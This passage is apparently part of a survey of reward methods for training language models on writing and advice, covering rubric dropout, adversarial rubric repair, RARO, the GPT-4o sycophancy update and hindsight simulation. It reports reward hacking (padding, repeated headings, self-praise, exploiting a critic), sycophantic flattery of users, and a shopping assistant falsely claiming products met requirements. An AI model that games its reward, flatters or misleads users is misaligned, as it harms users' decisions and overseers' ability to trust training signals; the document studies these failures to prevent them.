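Random removal leaves an answer's average advantage in the same proportion to the others but adds noise. For an answer whose score differs from the group average by c_k on criterion k, dropping each criterion with probability f adds a variance of

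f(1 − f) × sum of c_k²

If an answer leads by 6 points, its expected lead at f = 0.5 is 3 points. The standard deviation is 3 if the whole lead comes from one criterion, but 1.2 if it comes from six criteria worth a point each. An answer that is better in many ways therefore gives a clearer signal than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

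GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 models' outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is at least 20 times as expensive, served as an independent judge. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
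| ResearchQA (science) | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who used the independent judge to stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is more useful as a safeguard when nobody can check the scores often. Without dropout, answers late in training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

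Two variations suggest why dropping criteria works. Dropping similarly worded criteria together helped more, since a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers did worse than no intervention, possibly because the policy was learning to game those criteria. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

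### Repairing the rubric itself

*RubricArmor* looks for gaps in the rubric and repairs them before training begins, whereas dropout and early stopping leave the criteria unchanged. One language model tries to write a poor answer that earns full marks. If a separate judge confirms a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

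The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety. On average, rubrics written in one step picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Accuracy reached only 72.8% when the repairs used ordinary extra answers instead of deliberate attempts to cheat, so the attacks contributed to the gain. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the attacker can find only defects that the judging model recognises, which is a serious limit for prose. In chat, accuracy rose less than average, from 64.4% to 68.5%.

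A rubric written before training can also miss habits that the model develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) makes this argument, as Mahmoud and colleagues summarise it, and revises the criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such updates as a next step for their own setting but did not test them. As with collecting fresh preferences for a reward model, whoever compares the answers must be able to see what is wrong with them. If the comparison is done by a model that favours the same things as the grader, the new criteria may reinforce the habit they should correct.

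### When nearly every answer gets full marks

A rubric can also fail through saturation, when most of the policy's answers score near the maximum and the rubric can no longer separate them, even though they are far from perfect. In the medical run without dropout, Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model earned an average of 98.0% of the available reward between updates 400 and 600, while the independent judge's scores on HealthBench-Hard were falling.

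When every answer to a prompt gets full marks, the prompt is only wasted. It is more dangerous when almost every answer does. If 15 of 16 answers get full marks and the grader marks one criterion unmet in the last, the standard formula gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 and the others +0.26 each, however small the criterion's weight. The whole update then depends on one verdict, often about a borderline phrase, from a grader that may be wrong.

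*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proposes comparing strong answers and writing criteria that separate them, much as RubricHub does in its last stage. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it for the finding that errors in the reward matter most among the highest-scoring answers, which a well-trained policy mostly produces. In the tests for *RubricArmor*, rubrics made this way averaged 74.0%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. They gained most on reasoning and knowledge. On the two chat sets, they did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other, so the approach may help less when nobody can say exactly why one strong answer is better than another.

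Making a rubric stricter can cause a different kind of tie. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested a version that merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing verdict. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then got the same reward, and coverage was lower than when the criteria were split into several groups. A useful rubric has to be strict enough that answers can fail it and detailed enough to show which of two imperfect answers is better.

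### How much of this applies to writing

Most of these results come from medicine and science, where a judge can at least check facts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main source of evidence on writing, reports an improvement in writing scores. The researchers trained separate policies for four fields and scored them on the same general criteria, such as addressing the request first and avoiding repetition. Training on a weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Protocol-level rubrics raised the writing score by 24.3.

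One reason may be that writing rubrics are harder to satisfy with a bare mention. Naming an item without developing it added only 1.3 points to the writing reward, too little to distinguish from zero. But adding unrequested material earned 18.9 points, so padding was still rewarded. The researchers don't know why the trained writing models didn't start padding, but suggest that they may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on.

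The judges are another possible reason. Without a rubric, two language models preferred the trained writer in nearly every pair where they had a clear preference. The automatic judge of R1's stories similarly favoured them far more than student readers did. If model judges and readers value different things in prose, a model's writing could get worse for readers without any of these scores falling.

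A model that learns to game rewards in another field can also get worse at writing. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on health prompts with a bonus for self-praise, its WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 3.3. The same training without the bonus lowered it to 4.1. Self-praise is a realistic risk in writing training too, since Jia and colleagues' model learned it from a scalar reward model with no deliberate bonus. It is one of the easier habits to catch, because readers will notice it when they compare answers from early and late in training. Smooth padding, or a boring plot that meets every criterion, is much harder to catch with a rubric.

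## Rewards computed from human-written text

Rubrics and preference labels are both attempts to measure the qualities that make a text good. Experts' finished writing already has those qualities, whether or not anyone can list them, and there is a lot of it. Developers can use it without collecting new labels, but they still need a way to compute a score from it.

### Making a known answer more probable

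An expert's answer rarely comes with the reasoning that led to it, so a model can't learn the reasoning by imitation. A likelihood reward gets around this. The policy reads a question q and writes some reasoning z. The training program then inserts a known good answer, a*, and computes how probable the policy finds it at that point. The usual form, according to Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, is

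reward = log π(a* | q, z)

where π is the probability that the policy assigns. Suppose the answer to a chemistry question is "sodium chloride". If the policy gives it a probability of 0.8 after one line of reasoning and 0.2 after another, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61, and training reinforces the first line.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of this kind, VeriFree and RLPR, for subjects such as economics and chemistry. Both replace the checker with the policy's own probability of the correct answer, π(a* | q, z), where q is the question, z is the reasoning and a* is the correct answer. If the policy wrote many answers after the same reasoning, and a checker gave 1 for each exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward would approach this probability. When the probability is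 0.8, a single sampled answer would still get a reward of 0 one time in five, and computing the probability directly removes that noise.

The equivalence holds only if there is one acceptable answer with one acceptable wording. If the reference answer is "sodium chloride", then "NaCl" is also correct, but reasoning that leads the policy to prefer "NaCl" makes "sodium chloride" less probable and so lowers the reward.

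Gurung and Lapata (2025) applied the idea to fiction, using the next chapter of an existing book as the known text. The policy reasons about the story so far and receives a higher reward if its reasoning makes that chapter more probable. Because a chapter has thousands of tokens, it helps to average their log-probabilities instead of adding them up. Perplexity, a common measure, is e raised to the negative of that average. If reasoning raises the average from −2.0 to −1.9, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7.

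The problem with "NaCl" is far worse when the reference is a chapter of a story. If the author sent the detective to the harbour and the policy's reasoning plans an equally good chapter at the victim's house, the author's chapter becomes less probable and the reward falls. The reward also never scores chapters the policy writes, so it can't discourage padding or clichés in them.

Cai and colleagues tested likelihood rewards as a baseline for their own method. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the better of two versions raised accuracy in mathematics from 44.2% to 49.3%. In poetry, which GPT-5 scored out of 100, it raised the score only from 54.0 to 55.4, while fine-tuning the model on experts' poems raised it to 65.4. We would expect this pattern if the reward suits tasks with one right answer. But the models were small and had no earlier training in reasoning, so the result is weak evidence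 of how well chapter prediction works with a stronger model.

### Turning writing into multiple choice

Zhang and colleagues at Baidu train a model to choose the better of two responses, so open-ended prompts don't need a single right answer. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with a better and a worse response. The model sees the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons, and picks A or B. A rule checks the choice against the preference label, as it would check an answer in mathematics. Reusing existing labels avoids new annotation, but the method inherits any mistakes in them.

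When the policy was trained only on these questions, its responses became very short because its whole answer was a letter. The researchers therefore added ordinary training, with a weight of 0.1, on about 1,000 open-ended prompts, using a reward model to score the responses. They compared this mixture with training on a reward model alone, using the same number of samples and computing budget. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

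| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Multiple choice plus a little reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The method helped the two reasoning models more. For the first, 73% of the 3.29-point advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Creative Writing v3, both of which are judged by language models. The responses were about as long as those of the model trained on the reward model alone, so length doesn't explain the gain.

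The prompts explain some of the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues drew the open-ended prompts for both methods from the preference datasets, the advantage shrank to 1.75 points, and the score on one of the two creative writing benchmarks was slightly lower than with the reward model. The labels alone can't account for the improvement, because direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, reached only 33.77 with the same pairs. Training a model to judge other people's texts apparently also improves its writing. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the small reward-model term, because the main comparisons don't include a run with that term alone.

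### Learning to pass for an expert

Cai and colleagues build their pairs without preference labels. They assume that the expert's answer is better than the policy's and train a critic to tell which is which. Their method, RARO, works as follows:

1. The policy reasons and writes several answers to a question that an expert has answered.
2. A critic sees each answer next to the expert's, reasons about them, and names the expert's or declares a tie.
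3. The critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer correctly. The policy earns 1 when the critic names the policy's answer instead. Both get part of the reward for a tie.
4. The same language model plays both roles, and one update trains it in both.

The tie option matters late in training, because a critic that can't tell two answers apart would otherwise guess, and the policy would learn from random rewards. If the critic gets a reward of 0.55 for a tie, it does best to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. Answers that all tie then get equal rewards and cause no update. The reward for a tie has to be more than 0.5, since a random guess is right half the time.

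The policy also learned ways to exploit the critic's errors, and it cycled through them as the critic lost its ability to detect old ones. The researchers therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from earlier rounds. Without these older pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% in mathematics instead of 41.3%.

The table shows the results at 7 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as the judge of the poems.

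| Training | Mathematics | Poetry score (0–100) | Wins against experts' poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Likelihood reward | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Answer key | 66.2% | – | – |

In mathematics, RARO achieved about 60% of the gain from training with an answer key. In poetry, its advantage over the other methods was also large, but training was less stable. The policy's and critic's rewards fluctuated, as did the validation score, although the score rose overall. Nobody reported whether readers liked the poems.

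A critic that only has to identify the expert's text can also succeed by relying on irrelevant features, such as punctuation habits. Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic's explanations, and its preferences could change greatly between training steps. A developer therefore can't easily check what the policy is learning to imitate.

### Graders that prefer machine-written prose

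A team at Meta tried to solve this problem by keeping the criteria in writing, and described the work in a September 2026 blog post and then in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The team started by testing existing graders. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a good computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as writers and as judges.

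The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination. When they scored the sections against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had designed, the machine-written section won every time. The test controlled for length and order, so neither can explain the preference. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) cites earlier research in which reward models gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, so similar surface features other than length may have influenced these judges.

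The test assumes that the published section is better. This is reasonable for well-chosen papers, but no readers compared the two versions, and some of the machine's sections may have been good. Model judges also don't always prefer machine writing. GPT-5 preferred the experts' poems to those of Cai and colleagues' small models most of the time. The danger is probably greatest with strong writers, because their faults are harder to spot.

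### Aligning the criteria with experts

Meta's method starts with a set of instructions for writing rubrics, and improves the instructions instead of any single rubric:

1. A model follows the instructions to write a rubric for each paper, and a judge scores the expert's section and the machine's against it.
2. A second model revises the instructions to widen the gap between these scores in the expert's favour, with orders to rely on real quality and not on superficial signs of human authorship.
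3. After several revisions, the researchers keep the best version and train the writing model on the resulting rubrics.
4. They repeat the process against the trained model to find faults that remain.

The instructions have a length limit, so the second model has to refine its criteria rather than keep adding more. The revised rubrics rewarded sections that were brief, kept to their purpose and used carefully chosen details. The first test of these revisions used only 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which were held out to check that the result generalised.

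The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. They trained separate versions to continue stories and to write sections of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where the expert's text gets 10.

| Writer | Paper sections | Story continuations | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
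| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores come from Meta's own learned criteria, so they favour a model trained on them. For papers, the researchers reduced this advantage by making three sets of rubrics, training on two and reporting each model's lowest score. On the held-out third set, the model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

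On the second set of rubrics, eight of the ten models, including Qwen before training, scored above 10. Most machine-written sections therefore ranked above the experts' own, even though the rubrics were designed to favour experts. The researchers had tuned this set against one model's remaining faults, so it may not have suited other writers, or GPT-5.6 may have applied the criteria differently from the judge used for tuning.

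Good criteria also need a capable grader. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the experts', while the stronger judges favoured the experts'. A model of that size could not have supervised its own training on these tasks. Meta attributes part of the poor Wikipedia result to a weak grader. Missing knowledge may be another cause, because the writing model received only a title and a heading, and a rubric can't supply facts the model doesn't have.

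### What 38 judgements can support

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). Novaknown points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgements. In 18 blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the original Qwen 16 times. The other 20 judgements compared story continuations, and the trained model won 19. The paper describes both tests as small preliminary studies by the authors, so the team may have made all 38 judgements.

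The samples are small, but the trained model won most of the comparisons. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from about 65% to 99% for papers and from 75% to almost 100% for stories. Chance is not a plausible explanation for either result. The choice of raters is a bigger concern. An author is an excellent judge of whether a section suits the paper, but these authors had also spent months thinking about the faults their method was meant to remove. The original Qwen tended to turn each section into a short version of the whole paper, and they would have recognised that fault at once.

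The judgements therefore support the claim that training improved this model in the opinion of the people who designed it. For the problem to be solved, independent readers would have to find the trained model's writing about as good as the experts', and nobody ran that comparison. People also didn't compare the model with Claude or GPT-5.6, so its lead over them in the table is based on automatic scores. The paper makes more modest claims than the announcement, noting that the trained model's sections still had flaws and that better rubrics and graders could find more of them.

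### Where expert text runs out

Expert text is plentiful for genres that people publish. Meta took its stories from public-domain books, some by winners of major literary prizes, and its Wikipedia sections from articles with one of the site's two highest quality ratings. But the researchers had to discard passages that the model could reproduce from memory, which favours obscure works over famous ones. Memorised text would do even more harm to a likelihood reward, because the policy would give a memorised passage a high probability whatever reasoning came before it. Public-domain fiction is also mostly old, and a model trained on it may pick up dated habits. Good cover letters and letters of complaint are mostly private, and there is seldom a record of whether they worked.

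A reward for resembling experts also stops being useful once the policy writes as well as they do. RARO rewards its critic for identifying the expert's answer, even when the policy's answer is better. If the policy began to write better poems than the experts, the critic would earn the most reward by picking the weaker poem, and training would push the policy back toward the experts' level. Meta hopes to train models that write better than people, but its method also widens the gap in the expert's favour each time. Multiple-choice questions don't have this particular limit, because a label can mark a machine's text as the better one.

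Advice is the hardest case for all these methods. Cai and colleagues suggest using highly rated answers on question-and-answer websites as expert text, and these may be enough for programming questions. But a good reply to one tenant about a withheld deposit may be wrong for another who has no written lease, and the published reply doesn't show what the expert would have asked the second tenant. A model can learn from such text how competent advice usually reads, but it needs some information from the person asking to learn whether its advice suits them.

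## User reactions as a reward for advice

Users can tell a developer whether advice suited them, and chat services already collect such reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are plentiful and cost almost nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a thousand rated one answer each week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings weekly, more than seven times the number of preference pairs used to train DeepSeek's helpfulness model. Users also know their own circumstances, which a hired annotator has to guess.

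The weakness of these ratings is that they measure how good advice seems before the user acts on it. If a tenant clicks thumbs-up after reading that she is certain to recover her deposit, then loses her case three months later, the training data still records the answer as a success. An early rating is enough for some requests, since anyone who asked for a recipe without eggs can see at once whether the answer contains eggs, but most of the value of advice comes later.

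A rating usually covers only one answer, so a developer would train a reward model on the ratings. This model would learn to give high scores to whatever tends to please users, including agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

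OpenAI trains its chat models on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

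Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

With w = 0.2, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. Suppose another change, perhaps to memory, would alone reduce the original lead from 0.2 to 0.1. Each change would pass if tested separately, but if their effects add up, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO would then reinforce flattery as strongly as if the margin were large.

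OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. The thumbs ratings are a likely cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

The company's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because training had just begun to use thumbs ratings as a reward, high ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved.

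OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Test results were good, and the company released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers raised a concern that the metrics had missed, but they didn't identify the fault. One case can't show how reliable such impressions are, because testers may also have doubted updates that turned out to be harmless. But the concern was a good reason to look further, for example by comparing the two versions' replies to users who were clearly in the wrong.

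OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over problems such as deception and unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let users opt into an early trial, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to keep using feedback but to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily, though it did not explain how it would measure that. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could use negative ratings to find bad answers for people to examine, without rewarding the model for positive ones.

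### Experiments on flattering advice

OpenAI's account describes one product and has no control group. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on how flattering advice affects the people who receive it.

They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The top comment on each post, which the researchers used as the community's verdict, had found the poster at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The models could give only a verdict, so the figure doesn't account for any criticism a full reply might have included.

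Next, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply. Half of the replies were based on GPT-4o's own answers, which took the poster's side. For the others, GPT-4o rewrote its answers to follow the arguments of the Reddit comment that blamed the poster.

In a live experiment, another 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The model had hidden instructions to treat each person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattering advice than after critical advice, on seven-point scales.

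| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering model more. Adjusting for age, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effects. Participants described both versions as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently mistook agreement for impartial judgement.

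The preference for flattery is modest, but training can amplify it. If ratings in the live experiment follow a bell curve, the published margin of error implies that, with one user of each model picked at random, the user of the flattering model would rate the advice higher than the user of the critical model about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs with this preference would score the flattering answer about 0.36 points higher. Collecting more ratings would only make the reward model learn the bias more reliably, because the bias favours agreement in every conversation.

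The experiments don't isolate the effect of flattery, because they had no neutral adviser. Some of the difference may come from the critical model, which was told to find fault and so would also give bad advice to people who had done nothing wrong. The live experiment deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was to blame, so participants who became less willing to apologise may sometimes have been right. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict gives more reason to think that flattery served people worse. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

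Even so, the results are strong evidence that users' ratings reward agreement itself. An exploratory analysis also found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A rubric could include a criterion for considering the other person, but a user who hears only their own side may not notice that the other view is missing.

### Rewarding consequences instead of reactions

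If users rate advice too early, one solution is to collect their ratings after they know how it turned out. But waiting for real outcomes is slow and lets people suffer the effects of bad advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the outcomes, a method they call hindsight simulation.

A user's immediate rating of advice depends on what they predict will happen, and the model's advice can change that prediction. The model can therefore raise the rating by improving the outcome or by making the user too optimistic. Showing the user the outcome before asking for the rating removes most of the benefit of false optimism.

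Their main test was a shopping assistant:

1. A language model plays a shopper who needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The policy can see the details of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
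4. A language model acting as the shopper compares two such interactions and chooses the better one, taking the results into account. For the comparison method, it chooses before seeing any result.
5. The policy trains on 10,000 of these preference pairs, either through a reward model or directly.

Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the world model. The researchers used a fixed rule to score the real benefit to the shopper, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest one costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

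The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained through a reward model. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one example, a shopper was choosing among three televisions, none of which had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did.

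Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
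| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically identical, so a developer relying on them could not have told a misleading assistant from an honest one. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

A language model supplied the immediate feedback used in training, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly real users' ratings would corrupt a model. The participants also had a simple task, for which the researchers set the requirements and the models wrote the replies in advance. But the central finding comes from human participants, and it concerns the gap between early approval and later benefit that makes advice hard to train on.

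### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated outcome is also a proxy reward, but Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model are less dangerous than mistakes in the user's predictions, because a developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The policy then can't get a better simulated outcome just by sounding confident.

This protects against persuasion, but not against a simulator that is wrong about what works. Suppose a written demand recovers a deposit 60% of the time and a court claim 70%, but the simulator estimates 80% for the demand. Training would teach the model to recommend the demand. Simulating more tenants wouldn't help, because the simulator would make the same mistake each time.

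The shopping test hardly examines this problem, because the researchers had generated the products and a correct answer about each feature already existed. Using the assistant's own small model as the world model produced only slightly lower utility than using the large one, and the difference was little more than the reported uncertainty. That is encouraging for decisions whose results someone can look up, but predicting how a landlord will react to a letter is much harder.

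The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping an otherwise accurate simulation after N periods. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between two policies. With monthly periods and γ = 0.9, the error after a year of simulation can be up to 25% of that difference. With γ = 0.98, for someone who cares more about the distant future, it can be up to 77%. Career advice would need a far longer simulation, which would give the world model more chances to make errors.

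A developer might ask a sample of real tenants, some weeks after they received advice, whether they had recovered their deposits. The answers would come too late to score the batch that produced the advice, but they could improve the simulator for the next model. They would still be incomplete, since some tenants wouldn't reply and nobody would know how the same tenant would have fared with different advice.

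### How current models handle people in distress

Developers can also test advice against expert criteria, without waiting to see how it turns out. Much recent work of this kind concerns mental health. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

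The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in six leading models, using 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic helps AI companies test their models, as GeekWire notes, so it has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but Transluce's results are consistent with its findings.

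*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a Scale AI benchmark of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation has its own rubric. A language model drafted most of the rubrics, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three language models grade the replies by majority vote, and they agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

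The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria by weight, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' reference replies met 98.7%, though their authors could see the rubric. The median model did very well at avoiding certain faults and much less well at some of the things a good reply should do:

| Criteria | Met by the median model |
|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% |
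| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% |
| Compassion | 85.2% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% |

When a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help 35.3% of the time. In most of these failures, the guidance was incomplete or generic. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service.

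Users' ratings might well miss this kind of failure. Someone in distress may appreciate a warm reply without knowing that it should have included a safety step. DistressBench doesn't show that training on approval caused the pattern, because it tests finished models trained with many different signals.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers showed 22 models their own failed replies next to replies that met the missed criterion. Most of the lost weight (85%) came from criteria that a model could apply correctly when told about them, but without being told, it did not prefer the reply that met them. Only 4.1% came from cases where the model could not tell the two replies apart even with the criterion. A grader that relied on its own preferences would therefore often reinforce the omission, but could usually catch it if given the clinician's criterion.

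Some of this disagreement may be about style. Models preferred the alternative reply 10.4% of the time when a clinician wrote it and 34.0% of the time when another model did. The clinicians' criteria may also not always be right. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Longer replies also score higher, and adjusting for length moves Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. Training directly on these rubrics could therefore encourage padding, as medical rubrics have elsewhere, and the researchers advise against such training.

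All these tests focus on mental health, mostly on crises. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) extended testing to everyday stress and difficult relationships, with help from more than 80 licensed experts. These topics are closer to the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, where the user may want agreement more than advice.

Long conversations remain especially difficult. DistressBench includes 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and reviewers found sycophantic engagement in 15 of them. Rewarding good behaviour turn by turn may be hard because experts disagree about individual turns. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label individual turns in the benchmark's shorter conversations, the clinicians' agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of about 0.03). Their kappa was 0.64 when they used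 the written criteria to judge the final replies in the same conversations.

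## What human supervision consists of and what it costs

Developers buy several kinds of human work for training, much as clinicians did different jobs for DistressBench. Depending on the kind, an hour of this work may be useful for years or for only a single update.

### Five kinds of work

People can write model answers for the policy to imitate, but this can take a long time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work, has 1,320 tasks that experts with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own jobs. The average task takes an expert seven hours. A developer can use such an answer to fine-tune every later model, or as a reference for writing a rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did. The answer stops being useful as an example to imitate once the policy writes as well as the person who wrote it.

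A person comparing two answers labels which one is better and sometimes gives a reason. This is quick for short texts, but in GDPval, experts had to read a request, its reference files and at least two pieces of work with their sources hidden, and each comparison took over an hour on average. A reward model trained on the labels can score any number of answers. A label becomes less useful as the policy's answers grow less like either answer in the pair, though it stays correct for that pair.

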